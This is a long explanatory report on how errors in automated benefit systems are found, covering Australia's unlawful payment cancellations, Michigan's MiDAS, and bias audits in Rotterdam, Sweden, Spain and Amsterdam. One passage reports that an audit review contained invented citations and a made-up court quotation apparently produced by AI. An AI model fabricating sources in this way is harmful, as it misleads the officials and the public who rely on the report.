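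The calls cost about $36,000 and got farmers an estimated $1 million they would not otherwise have received. Farmers with the least land gained most, at 2.2 points. About 40% of farmers had no phone number on the state's register. J-PAL's *Using Cell Phones to Monitor the Delivery of Government Payments to Farmers* describes the researchers' worry that officers would neglect these farmers in favour of those who might get a call, but the researchers found no sign of this.

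The officers seem to have worked harder because they expected the reports. By the time the reports arrived in July, farmers had already cashed 95% of the cheques they would ever cash. Monitoring alone does not change a formula's output, so in an automated scheme, calls would help only if they made the staff in charge more careful, or if somebody read the answers and corrected the system.

The answers agreed with the bank records on whether a farmer had cashed the cheque in 88.6% of cases. They were less reliable for comparing officers. For 31% of pairs, the calls and the bank records disagreed about which officer had done better. Most of this disagreement came from the small number of calls per area, and Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that about 300 calls per area would remove much of it. They consider the calls good enough for deciding which officers to push to do better, but not for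 deciding whom to promote or suspend.

Calling people also reaches many who would never complain. Muralidharan and colleagues note that India's subsidised food system registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016, although it serves hundreds of millions of people and 32% of the food does not reach its intended recipients. But the results depend heavily on the list from which the operator draws its sample. Telangana's call centre used the land register, so it could reach farmers who had never received a cheque. A list of people who had cashed a cheque would have excluded those farmers and made it look as if every cheque had arrived. Even with the land register, the call centre could not reach anyone missing from it.

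### Designing a public reporting system

Surveys and random checks are best at answering questions somebody thought to ask. Reports from the public can also reveal faults nobody expected, which is one of Dai and colleagues' main arguments for aggregated individual reporting. In the June 2026 version of their proposal, people report particular experiences with one named system, an organisation analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain results lead to action. They know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI, and their working model is the vaccine database.

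What a scheme can achieve depends largely on who runs it. An organisation with its own AI system knows when it changed the software, can look up further records and can fix the fault, but it can also define the scheme narrowly or ignore the results. A body that uses somebody else's product has less control. A hospital that collects doctors' feedback on an AI note-taking tool, for example, can change how its staff use the tool and press the supplier to improve it. An outsider such as a charity or regulator can go to the press or the courts, but sees little beyond the reports.

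That last limit is serious for benefit systems. An outsider cannot compare a group's share of reports with its share of cases without knowing how many cases the group has. A charity that receives 40 complaints from one region cannot tell whether this is a lot unless the operator publishes its caseload by region. Publishing these totals would take the operator little effort.

The scheme's designers also have to decide whether to accept reports only from the people who use a system, or also from relatives and from staff who see its effects. For benefits, they could include advisers, who see many cases and know the rules. A detailed form makes it easier to trace the cause of a fault, but a long one puts people off. Dai and colleagues suggest offering the option to report at or after each interaction with the system. A benefits office could do this by printing a link on every decision letter,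 which would reach people who would never see an advertisement for the scheme.

Some groups will still report more readily than others. The organisation in charge can accept this and read the results cautiously, assume a limit such as *b*, or investigate a sample of reports to see how many are correct.

Dai and colleagues want the people running the scheme to be able to say which results would lead to action. One option is to name a harm in advance and act when a statistical test, such as the one for over-represented groups, raises an alarm. Another is to sort written reports by topic and have staff look for trends, such as a note-taking tool's mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The statistical test is harder for a reluctant operator to dismiss, but it detects only the kind of harm it was set up for. Sorting reports can reveal unexpected problems, but it relies more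 on judgement.

An alarm can be useful without proving that the system is at fault. An operator could commit to checking 300 random cases from any group the test flags, which would show fairly quickly whether the complaints reflect a real difference in errors. The officials in charge of Robodebt had made no such commitment, and when complaints surged they kept reviewing cases one at a time. If the checks confirm a fault, the operator can return to an earlier version of the software or change the rule, but an outside organisation would have to rely on publicity or a lawsuit.

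Dai and colleagues accept that such a scheme could fail if people send false reports to manipulate the result, too few take part, or the operator does nothing. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible. YouTube responded in public but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which gathers pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps, did lead to legislation. But outside projects often depend on grants and may not last, and UberCheats, a browser extension praised in 2021, no longer exists.

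## What do internal checks and official audits find, and what do they miss?

Operators and auditors can look for errors without waiting for anyone to report one, but what they find depends on what they check. Suppose a benefits office's software stops a payment after a claimant's third missed appointment. A procedural check tests whether staff did what the manual required, such as phoning the claimant first. A specification check tests whether the software follows its written rules, in this case by acting after the third missed appointment and never after the second. A check of the decision itself tests whether the law allowed the office to stop this person's money, and whether she missed the appointments. A system can pass the procedural and specification checks while every decision it makes is unlawful, as happened in Australia for more than two years.

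### "Must" becomes "may"

Since July 2018, Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework and its software. Private job agencies, known as providers, deal with most jobseekers and record their failures. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties. Someone who collects five demerits can end up in the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. After a third, they lose the benefit, get nothing for four weeks and have to apply again.

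Until April 2022 the law required officials to cancel the benefit after a third failure without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected the excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, the person might have missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

The process did not change. An official at Services Australia asked the jobseeker for her excuse and, if it seemed inadequate, recorded a failure. The software then cancelled the payment immediately, leaving no point at which anyone could consider whether to cancel it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful. There were 985 of them, affecting 964 people, before DEWR stopped them in July 2024.

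DEWR reviewed the cases because a lawful process might have reached some of the same decisions. It offered compensation only where it thought an official using the new discretion would have let the person keep their benefit. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payments in 651 cases, about two-thirds, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By DEWR's own later judgement, then, most of the cancellations were wrong as well as unlawful. The 604 people it had paid by that date received about A$1,445 on average.

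### Why the quality checks missed it

The mistake began while officials were drafting the law. DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the new wording, and didn't consider its effect on automated cancellations. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

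Both agencies then checked the system against that shared belief. Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the code matched its business rules, the written instructions for what the system should do in each situation. The rule was still to cancel, and the software cancelled, so it would pass such a test. DEWR's other reviews mainly covered providers' records and staff guidance.

Services Australia's quality checkers did check whether legislation supported decisions, and a separate team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm. But both agencies believed that the law still supported automatic cancellation, so neither group was likely to pick out these cases. Checking more files under that belief would not have helped, but all 985 cancellations were unlawful, so anyone who compared a single file with the amended law would have found the problem.

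The checks were better at finding places where the software didn't follow its own rules. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff found that the software was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long. They found a second fault with the same effect in June 2021, and the two faults together affected 1,165 people. DEWR's repairs introduced a third fault, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people before a routine check found it in February 2024. In May 2024 staff comparing the business rules with the software found a fourth fault, which dated from 2018 and had affected 88 people.

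Finding a fault did not always lead to a repair. DEWR fixed the first two faults only in August and September 2023, after programme staff discovered that people had been receiving wrong penalties. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), which DEWR commissioned, describes two faults as undetected for more than five years. The Ombudsman's timeline suggests that the earliest fault was fixed late partly because what the IT staff knew was not passed on and acted on sooner.

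### From the lawyers' warning to the pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter happened to warn it about the unlawful cancellations. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without a public announcement, and first briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November.

The first warning therefore came about 17 months after the law changed, and the halt came almost ten months after that. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as the lawyers raised concerns. But he thought it knew enough to stop by March 2024, and that by continuing it had made jobseekers bear the risk that it was wrong.

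Officially pausing a decision did not always stop the software from making it either. On 24 September 2024 DEWR also paused cancellations under another rule, which applied to people who failed to get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. The system still cancelled 45 more people's payments under that rule between October and December.

Parliament had foreseen some of this danger, and the same 2022 law required the head of DEWR to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding safeguards covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. DEWR worked on drafts in 2022 and 2023 but put them aside after the Robodebt Royal Commission to wait for government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman found this unreasonable because DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. In late October 2026, DEWR was still considering responses to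 a public consultation on a draft.

The framework might have prevented the error or ended it sooner, as the Ombudsman believes. The draft required reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. But DEWR told the Ombudsman that many of its protections already existed, so the department might have complied by listing the same checks that had failed.

### Were the decisions fair?

In his second report, in December 2025, the Ombudsman examined whether the decisions leading up to the cancellations had been fair. He looked at how often officials overturned what providers had recorded. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the jobseeker. Common reasons were a medical condition or confusion about what the person had to do. The software had suspended these people's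 payments while they waited to explain.

Earlier steps were no more reliable. Before someone enters the Penalty Zone, Services Australia assesses whether they can do what their provider has asked. It found that 51% of those it assessed between July and September 2024 could not. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the jobseeker had not disclosed before. People who were less able to speak up for themselves would have been more likely to enter the Penalty Zone. First Nations people made up 46% of those who unlawfully lost their benefit, compared with an average of 16% of the people using providers. The gap doesn't show which step caused it, but it was large enough to justify a closer look at each step, and DEWR held the data.

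The overturn rates were an available warning sign about providers, but the Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used them. DEWR also rated each provider's performance as high, moderate or low, and gave a "moderate" rating when it had too little data to judge. A provider with poor records could therefore get the same rating as one that had shown it was meeting expectations. The Ombudsman recommended publishing "not assessed" instead, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepts his recommendations.

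### Deloitte's review and its error rate

Deloitte's review mainly examined whether the rules in DEWR's software could be traced back to law and policy, according to DEWR's *Statement from the Secretary in response to the independent assurance review*. It did not cover Services Australia's systems or decisions made by people.

The documents Deloitte received listed more than 370 business rules but did not consistently link each rule to a section of the law or a policy. Rules about who had complied were mixed with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to work backwards from the code and the records to find out how the system had handled a person's case. A tribunal hearing that person's appeal would have the same difficulty, because DEWR could not reliably reconstruct the legal basis for what the system had done.

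Deloitte's review judged DEWR against the standard "three lines of defence" model. The first line is instructions and controls for front-line work, the second is oversight by legal, risk and programme staff, and the third is internal audit. Deloitte found all three underdeveloped, inconsistent or missing. The lines also depended on each other more than the model assumes, because an internal auditor has little to check a decision against without a record linking rules to law.

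Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance that the framework operated lawfully, but argued that the "detected error rate", which it calculated as less than 0.01%, was too low to justify suspending the whole framework. It compared 1,326 people harmed by known software faults over five years with a caseload of more than 640,000 a month. Those people equal about 0.2% of one month's caseload. The rate falls below 0.01% only if the caseload is counted again every month, which gives about 38 million cases over five years. Many of those cases involved no penalty, so the faults could not have affected them.

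The 1,326 also excludes the 964 people who unlawfully lost their benefit. Every decision of that kind was an error. Even for software faults, a low count of detected errors offers little reassurance, because the same review found DEWR poorly equipped to detect them.

The review itself contained serious errors. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, apparently produced by AI. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee (Newsday, 2025). The firm corrected the review in September 2025 and maintained that the changes did not affect its findings. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

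The report's main findings are probably still sound, because they rest on DEWR's code and documents, and the Ombudsman separately found that the software had departed from the law. But DEWR accepted and published the report, which was about the reliability of its automated system, without noticing that some of the sources were fictitious.

### Michigan's 93%

Michigan launched a $47 million unemployment insurance system called MiDAS in October 2013. It used fixed rules to compare records and flag signs of fraud, such as a claimant and her employer reporting different earnings. Sometimes it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings. It then sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the software could find her guilty of fraud. Until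 7 August 2015, it did so without any human review. The state charged penalties of four times the disputed sum, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect them.

Judges hearing individual appeals were the first to notice the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes the case of Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job. MiDAS still issued a fraud finding against him. In April 2014 a judge threw out the finding and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. In July another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information the agency had gathered.

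The judges saw what had gone wrong by comparing the accusation with the claimant's own documents. Some records had not survived the move from a 30-year-old mainframe. Others had arrived by fax, and MiDAS couldn't read documents scanned into the agency's separate filing system. A test that used only the data inside MiDAS would have missed the problem, because the evidence that cleared the claimant was outside it.

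Consultants working for the state also came across the problem in 2014. Their reports mostly praised MiDAS for making the agency more efficient. They noted that cases from the old system often lacked source documents, but treated this as a burden on staff, since such cases made up a third of their workload. The consultants were assessing efficiency, not how missing evidence affected the accuracy of fraud findings.

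The state's Auditor General published two reports in 2016, one on MiDAS and one on the agency's service to claimants. By then the agency had stopped making fraud findings by software alone. The 93% error rate came from the agency's own review of individual fraud findings made without human involvement, though people sometimes credit it to the Auditor General. The agency acknowledged that about 20,000 people had been falsely accused, and this figure is more credible because the agency had every reason to keep it low. The 93% rate applies only to those fraud findings, not to all the decisions MiDAS made. The Free Press also found people whom the agency had wrongly denied benefits without accusing them of anything.

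The agency then re-examined about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. The error rate was lower but still significant, so staff involvement had not made the process reliable.

Detection took about seven months, from launch to the first known rulings, and the agency took another 15 months to stop. One lawyer for the claimants argued that it should have switched off automatic findings in April 2014. As with Robodebt, each ruling helped one person while automatic findings against others continued. The claimants' class action took much longer. A state appeals court dismissed it, but in 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million.

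### Auditing many systems at once

Some audit bodies have reviewed algorithms across government without a scandal prompting them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using, some simple and some complex. It checked each against requirements for governance, data and modelling, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses that exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks or poor control over results.

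An audit like this can find that an operator has never tested for bias, or that too many staff can alter the software. It finds such gaps before anyone has complained, and it covers systems that affected people may not know about. But neither a missing test nor compliance with the requirements shows whether the decisions were biased or wrong. To learn how many were wrong, the auditors would have had to decide a sample of the cases again, as Michigan's agency eventually did.

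In 2024 the Court of Audit surveyed AI across 70 government organisations, which reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The survey covered many systems but in little depth, because it relied on organisations to know which systems they had and describe them accurately. It would therefore miss faults in any system an organisation had overlooked. Still, auditors can use the answers to decide where to look next, and organisations have little reason to lie when they admit they have not assessed a risk.

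Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, reported more reassuring findings in January 2023. After concerns about algorithms in the welfare system, it questioned software suppliers, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and 11 local councils, and found no evidence that the technology had harmed claimants or cost them money. It understood that staff were meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement. Many suppliers described their products as simple algorithms that reduced paperwork.

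The ICO's method could have detected a council that left decisions entirely to software, or that had no lawful reason for using people's data. It was poorly suited to finding wrongful refusals the councils did not know about. If the ICO had put the same questions to Australian officials in early 2023, they could have answered truthfully that a person considered every jobseeker's excuse before the system cancelled their benefit. They would also have said, sincerely, that the process was lawful.

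Eleven councils is also a small sample. If one council in ten had a harmful system, the ICO would have a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of finding none in 11 randomly chosen councils, even if it never missed one when it looked. Finding none in 11 random councils would be good evidence only that fewer than about a quarter of councils have such a system. The ICO chose its councils to be broadly representative, not at random, but that does not make a sample of 11 much more informative. Its finding is fair evidence against very widespread and obvious abuse, and weak evidence against less obvious errors.

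### Access, timing and scope

Official investigators can see evidence that claimants and charities would find harder to obtain. The Ombudsman read the emails in which Services Australia had questioned the new wording, and watched recordings of officials interviewing jobseekers. In one of the four investigations he viewed, the official imposed a penalty without offering a review. Deloitte analysed the code. Official investigators' findings also influence the operator. DEWR accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations, although he has no power to enforce them.

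Most of these investigations came late. The Ombudsman announced his inquiry seven months after DEWR had paused the cancellations, and Michigan's Auditor General reported after the agency had restored human review. The National Audit Office examined HMRC's Child Benefit checks after HMRC had stopped the first rollout. These bodies explained failures that somebody else had already found. Their explanations are useful for preventing future failures, but an operator can't rely on them to protect the people its system is harming now.

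The scope of an audit can also make a problem look smaller than it is. The 964 people in the Ombudsman's investigation all lost their benefit under the rule on persistent failures. He noted concerns about cancellations under the separate four-week rule, which were far more common, but did not investigate them. Welfare groups put the number of these cancellations at more than 80,000 in a single year, according to The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many were unlawful. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting compensation claims from the people most likely to be eligible.

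DEWR resumed cancellations under the four-week rule on 26 October 2026. Duggan, who heads DEWR, had made this conditional on successful software tests and better guidance for officials (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, 2026). Duggan expects cancellations for persistent failures to return in early 2027, once people are making the decisions the law leaves to them. The welfare groups, which sit on DEWR's advisory group, object that DEWR has not shown how the new process will prevent unlawful decisions.

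Auditors also depend on what the operator records and tells them. DEWR and Services Australia received 11,652 complaints about employment services between July 2022 and July 2024, 94% of them about providers. DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how the complaints about providers had ended or how many provider decisions jobseekers had challenged. It had also told him that an app already monitored suspicious patterns, such as a provider suddenly issuing many more demerits, and admitted that the app was unfinished only when he asked a second time. An inquiry that relied on a single questionnaire would have reported the app as a working safeguard.

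Deloitte recommended a register linking every business rule to the law or policy behind it. When Parliament amended a section, staff could then look up which rules depended on it. In 2022, staff would have been able to use such a register to trace the changed word to the rule that cancelled payments. But they would still have had to work out what the new wording meant, and because DEWR's staff believed that the amendment changed nothing, they could have marked the rule as up to date.

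## What can outsiders find by testing a system themselves?

The staff who checked Australia's payment cancellations shared their department's mistaken belief about the law. Journalists, charities and researchers have no reason to share an operator's beliefs, but they lack its records. To test a system, they need its code or written rules, the trained model, or data on what happened to the people it selected. They can then run the system on test cases or recompute its results, and compare how it treats different groups.

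Outsiders who obtain only the model can find out what raises a person's score, but not whether people with high scores had done anything wrong. They can count wrongful flags if they have the outcomes, but they can't explain those flags without the model.

### Comparing wrongful flags

Suppose a risk score picks benefit claims for investigation in two groups of 1,000 people each (the numbers are invented).

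| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims with a mistake | 100 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 800 |
| Flagged claims with a mistake | 45 | 120 |
| Flagged claims that were correct | 45 | 120 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 5% | 15% |

The wrongful-flag rate is the number of correct claims flagged divided by all correct claims, which is 45 ÷ 900 (5%) in Group A and 120 ÷ 800 (15%) in Group B. A person with a correct claim is therefore three times as likely to face an investigation in Group B as in Group A. The operator could correctly reply that the score is equally reliable for both groups, because half of the flags in each group are right.

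When one group makes more mistakes than another, an imperfect score cannot treat them equally by every measure. Suppose the office cuts the number of flags in Group B from 240 to 80, and half of them are still right. The group's wrongful-flag rate falls to 5%, the same as in Group A, but the score now catches only 20% of its mistakes, compared with 45% in Group A. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more. The wrongful-flag rate describes the risk to people whose claims are correct.

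To calculate that rate, an outsider needs to know how many correct claims each group made, including those the system didn't flag. Records of flagged claims don't contain this number, so it usually has to come from a random sample. An outsider who knew only that the score flagged 9% of Group A and 24% of Group B could not tell how much of the gap reflected real mistakes.

### Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by how likely they were to have broken the rules. Each year the city selected the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 on average, for investigation. Some had to produce bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

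The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine Wired, spent nearly two years obtaining the system. The city handed over the source code, a list of the 315 inputs and eventually the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. But the city accidentally left the real records, without names, in the file used to draw the charts.

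The journalists then made two copies of the records, one in which everyone was a woman and one in which everyone was a man, and ran both through the model. Since nothing else differed, any gap in the scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to exceed the high-risk threshold. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed it as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed it as a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records may describe people the model would rarely meet, such as someone over 60 with a small child.

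One possible cause was that the training data included too few young people. Age affected the score far more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. Yet only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative set would have included about 880.

Rotterdam did not release the outcomes of past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could compare how often the model flagged each group but not how often it flagged people wrongly. The model's overall accuracy was poor. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random. About 21% of randomly chosen recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not, which suggests that around 32% of the people the model selected had broken one and roughly two-thirds had not.

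The city accepted the findings and said its own tests had suggested the same. It had changed the inputs four times before giving up on the model in 2021, but confirmed that it had never used a bias test included in the model's code. It was working on a replacement "without any appearance of bias", but declined to share details.

The city had stopped using the model well over a year before the journalists published their investigation in March 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is therefore wrong to credit the investigation with forcing the suspension. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them. The journalists contributed by measuring the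 bias and making it public.

### Sweden's outcome data

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. It introduced machine-learning risk scores in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In 2018 the state inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the inspectorate's methods and kept using the model.

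Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet first asked the agency for information in October 2021. Over the next three years, it refused to tell them even how many people the model had flagged. As a test, they requested figures the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it replied that these were confidential. They then asked the inspectorate for the data behind its 2018 report. The inspectorate sent it, although the agency had refused to release the same dataset.

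The data covered 6,129 parents whom the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether each had made a mistake. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The journalists could use the random cases to estimate how many people in each group had made no mistake among all 977,730 applicants that year. Records of flagged claims alone don't include that number.

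| Comparison | How many times as likely to be selected | How many times as likely to be wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No degree and degree | 3.3 | over 3 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 |

The finding about women is the hardest to explain away, because women in the random sample did not make more mistakes than men. The result for people with a foreign background resembles that of the invented Group B. When the model flagged them, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it flagged people with a Swedish background, so an operator that checked only how often its flags were right could conclude that the model favoured them. Any one applicant's risk of being flagged was small, since the model selected only about 0.5% of applications.

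After the inspectorate's warning, the agency designed its own fairness test, which Lighthouse Reports obtained. A group fails the first stage if its share of the people flagged is less than half or more than double its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up about 44% of the random sample, so they could make up as little as 22% of the people flagged without failing this stage. The model would then be flagging about 3.5 times as many women as men. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the test, only the comparison by education failed the first stage, and it passed the second. The agency said it used the test but would not disclose any results.

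The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis. It argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This is unconvincing, since an investigation can be intrusive and leave people without money they are entitled to.

The journalists published in November 2024, about 11 years after the model came into use. Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed their methods, called on the agency to stop using it immediately. In June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection, and its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the journalists' article. The agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November 2025 because the processing had ended, and did not rule on whether it had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

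The agency gave Computer Weekly different reasons for stopping. It wanted to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI law, and it now received data on absences directly from employers. The timing suggests that the inspection mattered too. The halt came seven years after the inspectorate's warning.

### Spain's BOSCO software

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Suppliers check whether applicants qualify using government software called BOSCO, which applies fixed rules to the application and to records such as tax and social security data. After the government introduced stricter conditions, all existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. The number of recipients fell from 2.4 million to nearly 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million people qualified, according to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study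 source code* (2026). The drop doesn't measure BOSCO's errors, because some people no longer qualified and others may never have reapplied.

People whose applications had failed began contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. As a widow and pensioner, she was entitled to the discount even if she earned more than the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

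In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code, but the ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results, but not the code. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio disclosed significant errors in 2019 that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. The rules BOSCO applied dated from 2017, so the errors came to light within about two years. Civio found them before it had any right to the code, which it wanted so it could check for more.

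Civio took another six years to win the right to see the code. The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that releasing it would be dangerous. It also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, so anyone who was refused could still challenge the decision. A court rejected Civio's case in 2021, and the National High Court rejected it again in 2024, according to Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

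The Supreme Court overturned those rulings in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. According to Civio (2025), the court took into account that BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons. That weakens the argument that applicants can challenge each decision, because they can hardly tell whether a refusal was wrong if they don't know the reason for it. The court also pointed out that one error in the code can deny the discount to thousands of people, while a clerk's mistake affects only one. It gave the intellectual-property claim little weight because the state owned BOSCO and was not trying to sell it.

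The ruling set a precedent for other public algorithms in Spain, but Civio expects resistance. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) described a €25,000 grant for Civio to record which public bodies fail to comply and to choose two or three cases to take to court.

### Amsterdam tests its own model

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with better reasons for each, and hoped to avoid scandals like the childcare benefits affair. Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

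The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the project. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers had no such objection, and the city continued the project.

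Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
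| Applicants wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the share of flags that were wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every other measure here. The city chose the last measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

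The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do. Their choices were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases where a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to cases where one had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared.

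From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations than before, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

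Chance may account for some of this reversal. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. The margin of error on that 2.2-point gap would be about three points. If both rates were twice as high, the gap would only just exceed its margin of error. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the Pulitzer Center that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it.

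Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. A few months later he told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

There is a good case that oversight worked. The city set out what the model had to achieve, found within months that it wasn't achieving it, and stopped using it. By contrast, Rotterdam used its model for four years, and Sweden's agency used its own for twelve.

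Critics say the project should never have reached real applicants. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting bias between broad groups could still leave it in smaller ones, such as migrant women. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. The city had missed this bias because it had not looked for it.

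Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, complains that when the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to the caseworkers, whose choices its own test had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. The tests worked well as a check on the model, but the city was much slower to act on the bias they found in its staff.

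### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Sweden's agency told Computer Weekly that explaining how its system worked could help people "bypass detection". Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes the same argument. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) examined 51 information requests about the department's automated fraud checks. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part. In most of its full or partial refusals, it cited the risk that fraudsters would use the information. In four cases it released documents after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office. It did not give those documents to other people who had asked for the same information but had not complained.

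The concern that disclosure helps people cheat is reasonable for some details. If a model raises an applicant's risk score when their savings pass a certain level, a cheat who knows the level can report slightly less. Exact thresholds, and inputs that people can easily falsify, may have to stay secret while a fraud model is in use. Rotterdam and Amsterdam disclosed their models without any reported gaming, but this is weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because neither model stayed in use.

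Much of the information outsiders ask for would not help anyone cheat. A woman cannot avoid an investigation by learning that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. The Swedish agency withheld results like these and would not explain how they could help anyone evade its checks. The argument that disclosure helps cheats is also weak for software like BOSCO, which is supposed to apply conditions that are already public. If the code is correct, an applicant should learn little from it about how to qualify that isn't already in the law. The public most needs to find mistakes in the code, even though someone might exploit them.

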